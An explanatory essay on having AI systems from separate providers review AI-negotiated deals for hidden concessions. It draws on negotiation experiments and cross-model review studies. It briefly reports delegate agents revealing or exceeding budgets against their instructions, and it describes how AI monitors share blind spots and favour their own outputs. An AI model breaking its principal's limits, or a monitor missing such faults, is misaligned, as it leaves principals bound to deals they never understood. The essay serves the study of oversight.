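# Independent review of AI-negotiated deals by separate AI systems

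## Who negotiates, who reviews, and what a hidden concession is

Independent review of AI-negotiated deals is a proposed safeguard for people who let an AI system bargain for them. Before anyone signs, one or more other AI systems, often from other companies, check the text of the deal for terms that give away more than they appear to. Similarly, companies ask outside lawyers to read merger agreements, and house buyers hire surveyors whom the seller did not choose. With AI-negotiated deals, AI systems would do both the bargaining and the checking, possibly on agreements much larger and longer-lasting than any merger.

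The *principal* is the person, group or community with something at stake, and the *delegate* is the AI system that negotiates for it. The *counterparty* is the other side, including any AI systems it uses. The *draft settlement* is the complete text the two sides have produced but nobody has signed. A *hidden concession* is a term in the draft, an omission from it or a combination of terms by which the principal gives up something it would refuse to give up if it understood the effect.

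A concession is hidden when the principal does not understand that the draft makes it. A low price in plain figures is an ordinary concession, because the principal can see it and say no. Finding hidden concessions therefore requires both the draft and the *principal's brief*, a written statement of what the principal values and will not give up. A *reviewer* is an AI system, separate from the delegate, that checks the draft against the brief.

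### Four hundred star systems and a ban

In an invented case, two communities are dividing 1,000 star systems, and an even split would give each 500. The principal wants territory, but it also cares a great deal that nobody anywhere creates minds that suffer. The counterparty mostly wants territory, and it wants to run large numbers of artificial minds there with as few restrictions as possible. The two sides find what looks like a good trade. The principal takes 400 systems instead of 500, and in return both communities accept a ban on creating minds that suffer in all 1,000.

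The draft settlement defines suffering as a state that a mind reports, so the ban does not cover a mind built never to report suffering, whatever that mind goes through. The counterparty can fill its 600 systems with such minds without violating the settlement.

Suppose the principal counts each system it owns as 1 and subtracts some amount *w* for each system, anywhere, on which suffering minds exist. With an even split and no ban, the worst case is that the counterparty creates suffering minds on all 500 of its systems, which leaves the principal with 500 − 500*w*. The ban as the principal understands it is worth 400, which is better than that worst case whenever *w* is above 0.2. The ban as written is worth 400 − 600*w* in the worst case. That is 100 + 100*w* lower than the worst case with no deal, because the principal gives up 100 systems and the number of systems on which suffering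 minds could exist rises from 500 to 600.

Nothing in the draft is false. It contains a ban, the ban covers every system, and both sides could honour it. A reader who only checks whether the ban is there will tick the box. The trouble sits in a definition, possibly many pages away from the ban, and it becomes visible only to someone who asks what a mind would have to be like to escape it. (Definitions are one hiding place among several.)

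### Where a check fits into the negotiation

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how delegates might reach such a draft. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the arrival of very capable AI might go. In the sketch, the delegate first reads background documents and asks the principal about any preferences it is unsure of. It then chooses a bargaining strategy and talks to the other side's delegate through a neutral mediator. The mediator is another AI system, run by a trusted third party or, where the stakes are higher, perhaps secured by cryptography and transparent code. Each side can give the mediator private information that it will not pass on. The mediator looks for deals that all parties will think well of and proposes them to the delegates. If a delegate cannot judge something important on the principal's behalf, it asks the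 principal. The principal finally receives a proposal, with an analysis of the tradeoffs and of why it would be hard to get more.

The mediator helps the two sides find a bargain, but it does not replace a review, because parties can think well of a deal that is bad for them. The principal in the star-systems case, for example, would think well of any treaty that included a universal ban. Forethought also points out that a party will sometimes benefit from misrepresenting its position to the mediator. Because of impossibility theorems, designers cannot remove that incentive entirely without giving up many good deals, so they can only try to make such lies rarely worthwhile. The delegate's closing analysis also has a weakness, because it comes from the system that agreed to the terms. If the counterparty has misled the delegate about the definition of suffering, the analysis will repeat the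 mistake.

Forethought writes, "The kind of security needed for high-stakes applications isn't possible today." It also sees an unsolved problem in getting a delegate to serve its principal's deeper interests when pleasing the principal in the short term is easier. It advises practising on small matters first, such as the office temperature.

Separate AI systems could check the delegate's work at several points. One option is to check during the bargaining by using several delegates from different providers. Each receives the same brief and follows the same exchange with the counterparty. Either every delegate proposes terms, or one proposes and the others assess. The delegates then settle the terms together, under a rule the principal has set for combining their views. In the star-systems case, one delegate might accept the counterparty's definition while another insists on a definition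 that refers to what goes on inside a mind, and the principal could see from their disagreement which term to examine. A cheaper option is to run an older model beside the newest one and investigate each discrepancy. The drawback is that every delegate hears the counterparty's arguments, so a counterparty that can persuade one of them to accept a bad definition may be able to persuade the rest.

A dedicated reviewer starts only when the draft settlement is complete. It receives the draft and the brief. It need not see the messages that led to the draft, and without them the counterparty can try to persuade it only through the draft itself. For each item in the brief, the reviewer finds the clauses that ought to secure it and asks how the counterparty could obey those clauses and still defeat their purpose. It returns a list of suspected hidden concessions, each with the clause and the likely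 harm to the principal. The principal, not the reviewer, decides whether to sign or reopen the talks. A *miss* is a real concession that the reviewer fails to report, and a *false alarm* is a harmless term that it reports as a concession. A *panel* is a group of reviewers whose verdicts the principal combines, and it helps only to the extent that its members do not all err together. Forethought describes a similar tool for charters, treaties and constitutions. It would model the incentives that a set of rules creates, search for ways to exploit the rules strategically, and propose safer variants that keep the framers' intent.

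The last check happens after the text is final and before the principal signs. A system receives the exact text to be signed, the brief, and perhaps the earlier reviewers' reports. It decides only whether the signing may go ahead, and under a *veto rule* a single objection is enough to stop it. This check can catch a clause that changed after the earlier review. The closest match in the literature is the "guardian angel" in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a system that warns people when they may be about to do something they could seriously regret and helps them think through what they want. Forethought lists signing a contract without reading the fine print among the errors that this family of tools might prevent.

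These checks can run one after another, and a cautious principal would probably want more than one. The reason to use AI systems for them is mainly speed. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes a future in which delegates find complicated bargains in minutes. People cannot read long treaties at that pace, and waiting weeks for human lawyers to review each bargain would remove much of the benefit of automated negotiation.

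### What happens when people hand over the bargaining

A sceptic might say that a good enough delegate needs no reviewer, or that the principal will notice when a deal is bad. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested something close to the second claim, with real goods. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set up a classified-ads market for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Each had a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each participant, for less than ten minutes, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style, and the answers became the instructions for that person's agent. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat platform. Nobody could intervene, and no agent went back to its human for approval. (Anthropic adds that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.)

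Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The participants did not know how the runs differed. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

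Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. In the mixed markets, people with an Opus agent closed about two more deals than people with a Haiku agent. Across all four runs, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken folding bicycle, with the same owner and buyer, sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference after the analysis controlled for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

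The people on the losing side mostly did not notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both parties, participants gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied, but the difference could be due to chance. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher, which could also be due to chance. They made these rankings with the results of all four markets in front of them.

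This evidence is limited. The participants were volunteers from one company, and a few dollars on second-hand goods may be too little to notice. Someone can also sensibly prefer the more expensive bundle because it has better things in it. Anthropic says that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and no agent had reason to bury a concession in a contract. Still, the losses were in prices, which are about the easiest term to compare, and the principals did not sense that anything was unfair. People who miss a bad price are unlikely to notice a bad definition in a contract. The short interviews also left gaps in what the agents knew, and one agent bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned. A reviewer working from the same brief would have missed that mistake too.

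The gap between strong and weak delegates also appears with larger sums. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, collected 100 real products, from electronics to cars and houses, and had AI agents negotiate over a sample of 50. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer was told not to exceed a set budget. Nine models played both roles against each other, with up to 30 rounds of bargaining per sale. To measure the effect of using a weaker model, Zhu and colleagues took sales in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, had played both sides, and replaced it on one side with a weaker model. Weak sellers earned 9.5% less on average, and the worst of them, GPT-3.5, earned 14.13% less. Weak buyers paid roughly 2% more.

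The outright errors matter more for the case for review. A budget is about the simplest brief a principal can write, a single number not to exceed, but Qwen2.5-7B exceeded it in 11.76% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.25%. Stronger models did so less often, but o3 still exceeded it in 2.73%. Some buyer agents paid more than the listed retail price. In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often began with the seller asking about the budget. The buyer revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary, and the seller then moved its offers towards that figure. These models are old, and current ones would presumably keep to a budget more reliably. A few lines of code could also catch this mistake. No such code exists for a brief like "no suffering minds anywhere", and the harder a brief is to put into numbers, the more the principal depends on somebody's judgement of the text.

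A more recent paper, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a delegate that understands what both sides want will bargain well. Two agents negotiated the purchase of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery time, warranty and interior. Each agent had private weights for how much it valued each term. In some runs, one or both agents also received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. The table shows the average outcomes for Qwen3-235B, with 100 trials per row. A score of 0 means the outcome was no better for the agent than walking away, and 1 means it was the agent's ideal contract.

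| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's outcome | Seller's outcome | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained and the seller lost. Cosentino and colleagues read the agents' reasoning traces and found that informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. These agents then moved their offers towards what the other side wanted without reliably getting something they valued in exchange. For example, sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who kept theirs. Requiring each agent to fill in a template before every offer, stating what it would give and what it would ask for, did not make the agreements more efficient.

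The final price followed the first price that anyone proposed much more closely than it followed either agent's weights. Cosentino and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, the tendency to adjust from whatever number comes first. They did not set the opening prices, so the link is a correlation, and it comes from 123 negotiations over one type of car. If it holds more widely, it should worry a principal whose counterparty supplies the first draft. If that draft defines suffering, for example, the delegates may anchor on the definition and edit its wording without asking whether a different one would serve the principal better.

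The reasoning traces also show that the agents in this experiment could describe the interests on both sides quite well and still agree to poor terms. The principal therefore needs to examine the text of the agreement, not just ask the delegate whether it understood the principal's interests.

None of these experiments had a counterparty that deliberately hid a concession, so they don't measure how often that would succeed. Delegates in them gave away value even though nobody was hiding anything.

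### Deals that people may have to make early

An owner who loses $27 in a bad bargain over a folding bicycle can be more careful next time, but some of the deals for which a review would matter most may not allow a second attempt. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) sets out the argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many writers hold that humanity should take time to learn and reflect before making lasting decisions about the world after AGI. Forethought replies that certain deals depend on nobody knowing yet how things will turn out. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning only if they agree to it before they know whether lightning will strike.

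The largest case concerns two great powers before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress speeds up dramatically. Each has a 50% chance of gaining a lead large enough to take nearly everything. In Forethought's illustration, the winner would end up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1, whereas a power-sharing deal would guarantee each side 5,000. If each power values resources logarithmically, every tenfold increase is worth the same to it. The gamble is then worth as much as a guaranteed 100 units (the geometric mean of 10,000 and 1), and the deal offers fifty times that. Under these assumptions, both sides prefer an even split as long as each one's chance of winning is between roughly 8% and 92%. Outside that range, the favourite would prefer the gamble, and once it has won, it has no reason to share.

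In an essay, Forethought makes similar arguments for private deals. Someone cautious about wealth could trade away part of a possible windfall, such as titles to stars, for a guaranteed minimum. Two people could also agree that one will pay the other if long reflection, with AI as the arbiter, vindicates a particular moral view. Both deals are possible only while the outcome is uncertain, so Forethought concludes that such deals must be made early or not at all.

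The star-systems treaty is partly a deal of this kind, because the even split it starts from has to be agreed before any community wins the race for the stars. A community that had already won would have no need to offer anyone 500 systems. The exchange of 100 systems for a ban rests on a difference in values and could in principle be made later.

Such deals would also be hard to undo, partly by design. No court has authority over two great powers, so Forethought looks to other means of enforcement, including AI systems that would uphold the terms even against the interests of the party that built them. If those systems work, they will enforce the text's definition of suffering as firmly as its ban. The principal may discover the loophole a year later and find that its own enforcement system holds it to 400 systems. Early losses may also be permanent for individuals in an economy where people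 can no longer earn back wealth by working.

Forethought warns about unwise deals, citing the vouchers for shares of national wealth that the Russian government gave all citizens in the 1990s, which most people sold almost at once for trivial sums. It suggests testing whether the parties understand the deal, adding clauses that void a deal if a later AI model judges that it was ill-conceived when made, and capping how much of a future claim anyone may stake, for example at 10%. It acknowledges that none of these guardrails is foolproof. A 10% cap applied to communities would have blocked even the honest version of the star-systems trade, because the principal gives up a fifth of its share. A voiding clause would suit the case better, provided that the counterparty agrees to include one and the later model interprets the definition correctly.

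If Forethought is right about timing, some of the most consequential agreements have to be made early, perhaps before anyone has built the security that high-stakes delegation needs. The principal can still order a review of the draft at any time before signing, without the counterparty's consent, which guardrails inside the treaty would require.

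## The case that different systems catch each other's misses

A principal who orders a review of a draft settlement can have one AI system read it once, have the same system read it twice, or have systems from different providers each read it. The argument for using different providers starts with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a reviewer misses 18% of hidden concessions (the figure is invented), and a second reviewer, from another provider, also misses 18%. If their misses are unrelated, the second misses 18% of the concessions that get past the first, so together they miss 18% × 18%, or 3.2%. A third reviewer of the same kind lowers this to 0.6%, or about one concession in 170. This product rule is attractive because nobody has to build a better reviewer.

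Multiplying the two miss rates is exact only if the misses are unrelated, but a second provider can help even when they are related. The share that both reviewers miss is the first one's miss rate times the second one's miss rate *on the concessions that the first has missed*. If the second reviewer misses half of those, the pair misses 9%, half as many as one reviewer alone. The benefit disappears only if the second reviewer misses everything that the first one missed. Someone who holds this view can therefore admit that AI systems resemble each other and still recommend a second one from another provider.

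Providers train their systems on different data and with different methods, which gives some reason to expect the systems to miss different problems. In the star-systems treaty, the principal needs only one reviewer to question the definition of suffering.

Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of harmless clauses, and these errors are unrelated too, two reviewers together flag 19% of harmless clauses and three flag 27%. The principal has to read all of these, so a panel's miss rate means little without its false-alarm rate.

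### Juries, duplicate programs and panels of judges

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the best-known argument for consulting many judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern version, in which a group chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that each member has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that members are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward 1 as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). If each member is right 82% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 91% of the time, and in a group of five about 96%.

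The majority of three does worse than the product rule because two of the three have to notice the problem. The difference is larger for a concession that is hard to find. If each of three independent reviewers has only a 30% chance of finding it, a majority finds it 22% of the time, less often than one reviewer alone. At least one of the three finds it 66% of the time. A principal that wants to catch rare, well-hidden terms should therefore read every reviewer's findings, whatever rule it later uses to decide whether to sign.

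Condorcet's theorem and the product rule both depend on independence. Independent votes are like tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, and enough tosses will reveal the bias. If the voters all make the same mistakes, a hundred votes carry hardly more information than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that votes are independent just because the voters do not influence each other. Voters often share evidence, a language and a way of thinking about the problem, and if one of these misleads one voter, it tends to mislead the rest. Reviewers from different providers read the same draft and the same brief, and may have learned from much of the same text, even if they never exchange a message.

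Engineers have tried to get independence by separating the people who write the software, as in N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed in 1978. Several teams write the same program from the same specification without consulting each other, and the system runs the versions side by side and compares their outputs. A mistake by one team should make its version disagree with the others. Avizienis hoped this might also save money, because versions that had not gone through the usual testing could be reliable in combination. He described the benefit of separate effort as a conjecture, and other researchers later tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The closest equivalent in AI bargaining is to have several delegates negotiate from the same brief.

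*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to AI systems that grade other AI systems' answers. At the time, researchers usually used one large model, GPT-4, as the grader. The paper compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run.

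Most of that lead did not come from pooling. Each of the three small models beat GPT-4 on those questions by itself, and the best of them reached 0.749. GPT-4 rose to 0.725 when its instructions told it not to overthink. The more lasting finding is that, on another set of questions, each judge was most generous to its own answers, relative to human graders, while the panel's scores were more even across models. This favouritism is a separate reason not to let the delegate's own model be the only reviewer of a draft it helped to write.

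### Four kinds of independence, and 150 planted errors

Grading an answer against a known solution is a different job from searching a text for faults. The closest test of the second job comes from Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, which separates four ways in which a reviewer can be independent of the system whose work it checks:

- Context: the reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work.
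- Time: it reviews the work once, with no memory of earlier rounds of review.
- Structure: it does not work under the system that it checks, so it has no reason to defer to it.
- Model: it is a different model, usually from a different developer.

A principal can get independence of context, time and structure without leaving the delegate's provider, by using a new copy of the delegate's model that receives only the draft and the brief, reads them once and reports directly to the principal. The case for using a different provider depends on how much model independence adds to these three.

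Song used 30 texts written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors (150 in total), one of each type: a wrong fact, an internal contradiction, a problem that would appear only in real use, something a reader could misunderstand, and something missing. Opus 4.6 reviewed its own work in four of the ten review conditions. In the other six, the reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each condition covered all 30 texts three times, for 900 review sessions in total.

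The table gives the average results per session. Recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found, and precision is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Reviewer | Saw the original request? | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
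| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Opus 4.6, new session | No | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Opus 4.6, same conversation | Yes | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.6, new session as a sub-agent | Yes | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.6, second pass in the same conversation | Yes | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

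An outside model had no clear advantage as a single reviewer. GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over a new session of Opus could be due to chance. Only the second pass in the same conversation differed significantly from the new session, and it did worse. Being an outside model did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight model. When given the original request, it found a fifth of the planted errors and scored below Opus checking its own work in the same conversation, but without the request it matched Opus's score.

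The product rule depends more on what a second reviewer adds than on how good each reviewer is alone, and here the outside model added more than a second session of Opus did. In the first run, a new session of Opus found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4, working from the text alone, found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), and they overlapped on 35 of those (41.2%). Two new sessions of Opus together found 64 (42.7%). The mixed pair's advantage was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22.

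We can check the product rule with the same counts. Opus missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If those misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54 of the same errors, but they had 65 in common. Song also reports that the pair found fewer errors than independence would predict, and claims only that the two reviewers' findings partly differ. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors found from 56.7% to just 58%. If its misses had been unrelated to the others', it would have found many of the remaining 65 errors, but it found two.

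A larger problem is that GPT-5.4 may be the better reviewer. To show that using different systems helps, the mixed pair has to beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, and the experiment does not show that it does. On the 29 texts where all the calls succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points with an interval from −2.1 to 10.3. A principal with access to one excellent reviewer might do nearly as well by running it twice.

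Some of the other results favour using a different model. Two sessions of the same model shared between 52% and 62% of their findings on average, while sessions of different models shared between 37% and 46%. Overlap can also fall because one model finds less, so this is weaker support than it looks. Opus in a new session had the highest F1 on code, but on the tutorials all six conditions with an outside reviewer scored above all four same-model conditions (30.1% to 42.1% against 17.4% to 24.5%). A treaty is presumably more like a tutorial than a Python function, so an outside reviewer may be more useful for deals than the overall averages suggest. But that is a guess from ten tutorials, and Song did not test the difference for significance.

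Among the conditions that the paper breaks down by type of error, no reviewer found more than 21% of the planted omissions, while GPT-5.4 found 58% of the factual errors. A hidden concession can be an omission, such as when a treaty bans suffering minds but doesn't specify who may inspect for them.

Outside reviewers also raised false alarms. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of these came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, most often when it claimed that a real feature or tool did not exist. In a deal, a reviewer might similarly object to a legal institution founded after its training ended.

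### How much weight the experiment can bear

Song is the only author, and the paper has not had formal peer review. The paper is unusually open about its data, some of which is poor. In one run in which Opus reviewed its own work, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced them and excluded the run. Another 14 sessions failed, leaving 856. The remaining Opus records have no raw output to check them against.

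Two details could have tilted the main comparison towards the mixed pair. All the texts were in Korean, and an automatic matcher decided whether a finding matched a planted error, partly by comparing keywords with a Korean description. In the first run, Opus wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in English, while the other reviews were mostly in Korean, so the matcher may have missed some of Opus's correct findings. GPT-5.4 also ran through a tool that can read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. None of its findings mentions the answer files, but this does not prove that it never read them. The headline figures also come from a favourable run. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Opus sessions found 30% to 42.7%.

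Song tried to repeat the comparison on public data from another benchmark, in which models had judged whether each of 900 AI responses contained an error. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus changed the share of faulty responses found by half a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Those models were from early 2024 and gave only a yes or no for each response, without listing errors, so Song concludes that the check neither replicates nor contradicts the main result.

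None of these texts was a contract, and nobody planted the errors to serve another party's interests. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models on planted and real software bugs. The best model's F1 was 0.847 on the planted bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. The real code changes were much longer, and a script guessed the locations of their bugs from the fixes, so part of the drop may come from errors in the answer key. Even so, the 56.7% coverage on planted errors is not a safe estimate of coverage on a deal that a principal would sign.

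### Other tests, and tools already in use

Software companies already offer tools for reviewing one vendor's AI with another's, ahead of the research. OpenAI publishes a plug-in that lets people who write code with Anthropic's Claude Code ask OpenAI's Codex to review it. Another tool, CrossAudit, will not run if the project's settings name the same vendor for the model that writes and the model that audits.

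Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how many faults CrossAudit's auditor catches. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to short Python problems, and Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, along with 150 correct solutions. The usual auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, caught 10.7% of the faulty solutions in one reading. Over eight readings, it caught 30% but also flagged 16% of the correct solutions. Twenty readings pooled from three model families caught 48.2% of the faulty solutions but also flagged 36% of the correct ones.

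*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes between a model that checks its own work, one that checks work by another model in the same family, and one that checks work from a different family. Song's experiment did not include the second case. Dong also tested whether the vendor rule itself helps, by replacing Terra with a stronger model from the same vendor as Haiku. Over eight readings, the share of faults this model caught was 26.4 percentage points lower than Terra's.

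That result supports using another vendor less strongly than it first appears, because the same-vendor model was less likely to rate a problem as serious enough to block the code. It also flagged only 3.3% of the correct solutions. When Dong counted every finding, serious or not, the result reversed. The same-vendor model caught 59.1% of the faults and Terra caught 34.5%, with false-alarm rates of 34% and 19.3% respectively. The two models also ran with different randomness settings, which made the same-vendor model's repeated readings almost identical. Dong concludes that the comparison does not measure auditing ability. It does suggest testing whether a second provider still catches more faults when both reviewers raise the same number of false alarms.

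Reviewer strength is also a confounder outside software. *PROVE* (2026) tested a method for detecting false answers to questions about medical images. It measured how often the checker rated a false answer as more suspicious than a true one, so guessing would score 0.5. Checking by another model scored 0.821 and self-checking scored 0.726, and the other model did better whichever system had written the answers. But the outside checker was GPT-5.4, which also scored 0.801 on its own answers, while the other models scored only about 0.645 on theirs. Much of the gain may come from giving weak models a strong checker.

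*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared a panel of models from different families with a single model that judged its own candidate answers, on seven benchmarks of questions with fixed answers. The panel did better on all seven, including when the researchers changed which model wrote the answers. It also beat a vote among repeated answers from one model on every benchmark where scores were not already close to the ceiling. This second comparison is better evidence that variety helps, because repetition alone did not match the panel. However, the benchmark questions had known solutions, and there is no known solution to check against when reviewing a deal for hidden concessions.

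Studies of code review come closer to an open-ended search, but they disagree on how much using different models matters. *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that only 11 of the valid review comments in its collection came from three models at once, while many of the others came from a single model, so it recommends combining models. *SWR-Bench* (2025) got better results by merging several independent reviews into one, but this worked whether the reviews came from one model or several, so at least part of the gain came from repeating the review.

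Kumar and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that their five models largely find the same bugs and that adding a second model to the best one lowers F1. But their figures for combined reviews cannot be right as described. They say they kept every finding from either model, which cannot reduce the number of bugs found, yet recall falls from 0.293 for the best model alone to between 0.195 and 0.226 for the pairs. This experiment therefore does not support their conclusion, though it may still be true. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) supports it with better measurements from another task.

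Giving reviewers different assignments can also make their findings more varied. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) gave each of its checking agents a different type of bug to look for, and the correlation between their results was only 0.05 to 0.25. In a small security audit, Song had three models examine two software libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. The findings overlapped by an average of 22.8% when one model took different roles, and by 15.2% when different models took the same role. Nobody checked whether the findings were real, so the low overlap may partly be due to false findings. But if roles produce nearly as much variety as providers do, a principal with access to only one provider can assign different roles to its model as an inexpensive substitute.

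Some misses do not depend on the choice of reviewer. In Dong's study, 57 of the 110 faulty solutions got past every reading by the first three model families. Two AI raters later judged that in 44 of these, the specification left unclear what the program should do. The equivalent for a deal is a gap in the principal's brief. If the brief requires "no suffering minds" but does not address minds that cannot report suffering, reviewers from every provider could compare the treaty with the brief and find no conflict.

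The most striking example of two checkers catching each other's misses pairs an ordinary program with an AI auditor, which differ far more than any two language models do. Dong planted faults in 140 sets of scientific data. The program, which checked the data against rules from its documentation, flagged 92 of them, and the AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112 and missed 28, close to the product rule's figure of about 26, which assumes their misses are independent. In another of Dong's experiments, a program that traced every reported number to its source flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their own records, but none of the 25 whose numbers were wrong in the same way everywhere. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

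A principal can use the same combination on a treaty. A simple program can confirm that every defined term has exactly one definition, that every cross-reference points to text that exists, and that the final text matches the one the reviewers read. It would miss the loophole in the definition of suffering, so the principal would still need an AI reviewer to find it.

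## The case that different systems share the same blind spots

When Avizienis proposed N-version programming, he could only conjecture that teams working apart would make different mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, comparing their programs won't reveal them, because the programs agree. A panel of reviewers has the same weakness. A *shared blind spot* is a kind of concession that several reviewers miss together more often than they would by chance. A principal with three clean reports cannot tell whether the draft is harmless or all three reviewers share a blind spot.

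Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the first experiment designed to test the conjecture. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests.

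Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as the roughly 126 one would expect from their individual failure rates if the failures were unrelated. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults appeared in at least two programs, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all appeared in programs from both universities. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with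 others. In a questionnaire, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem had been hardest.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment does have limits, which Knight and Leveson acknowledge in the original paper: most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the programs were short. Extra versions still improved reliability on average. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that when Knight and Leveson grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average group was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, although some groups were less reliable than some single programs. The average improvement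 was much smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

### Hard cases and easy cases

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown that joint failures like the students' can occur simply because some cases are harder than others, even if the programmers never talked or used the same textbook.

Their argument carries over directly to reviewers. Imagine that a principal picks reviewers at random from a large pool, and let *d* be the share of the pool that would miss a particular concession. If two reviewers are picked separately, the chance that both miss that concession is *d* × *d*. For any single concession, then, their misses are unrelated. But the principal does not know which concession the draft contains, so what matters is the average of *d*² over all the concessions that it might contain. The average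 of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

chance that both miss = (average of *d*)² + variance of *d*

The first term is the product rule. The variance measures how much concessions differ in how hard they are to find. It is zero only if all are equally hard to find, and positive otherwise. When it is positive, two reviewers will miss the same concession more often than the product rule predicts, however carefully the principal keeps them apart.

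The effect can be large. Suppose 10% of concessions are hard to catch and each reviewer misses 90% of them, while the other 90% are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them. Each reviewer then misses 9% + 9% = 18% of all concessions, the same rate as in the earlier arithmetic.

| Reviewers | Hard concessions that all miss | Easy concessions that all miss | All concessions that all miss | Product rule |
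| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 81% | 1% | 9% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 0.1% | 7.4% | 0.6% |
| 9 | 38.7% | almost none | 3.9% | less than 0.0001% |

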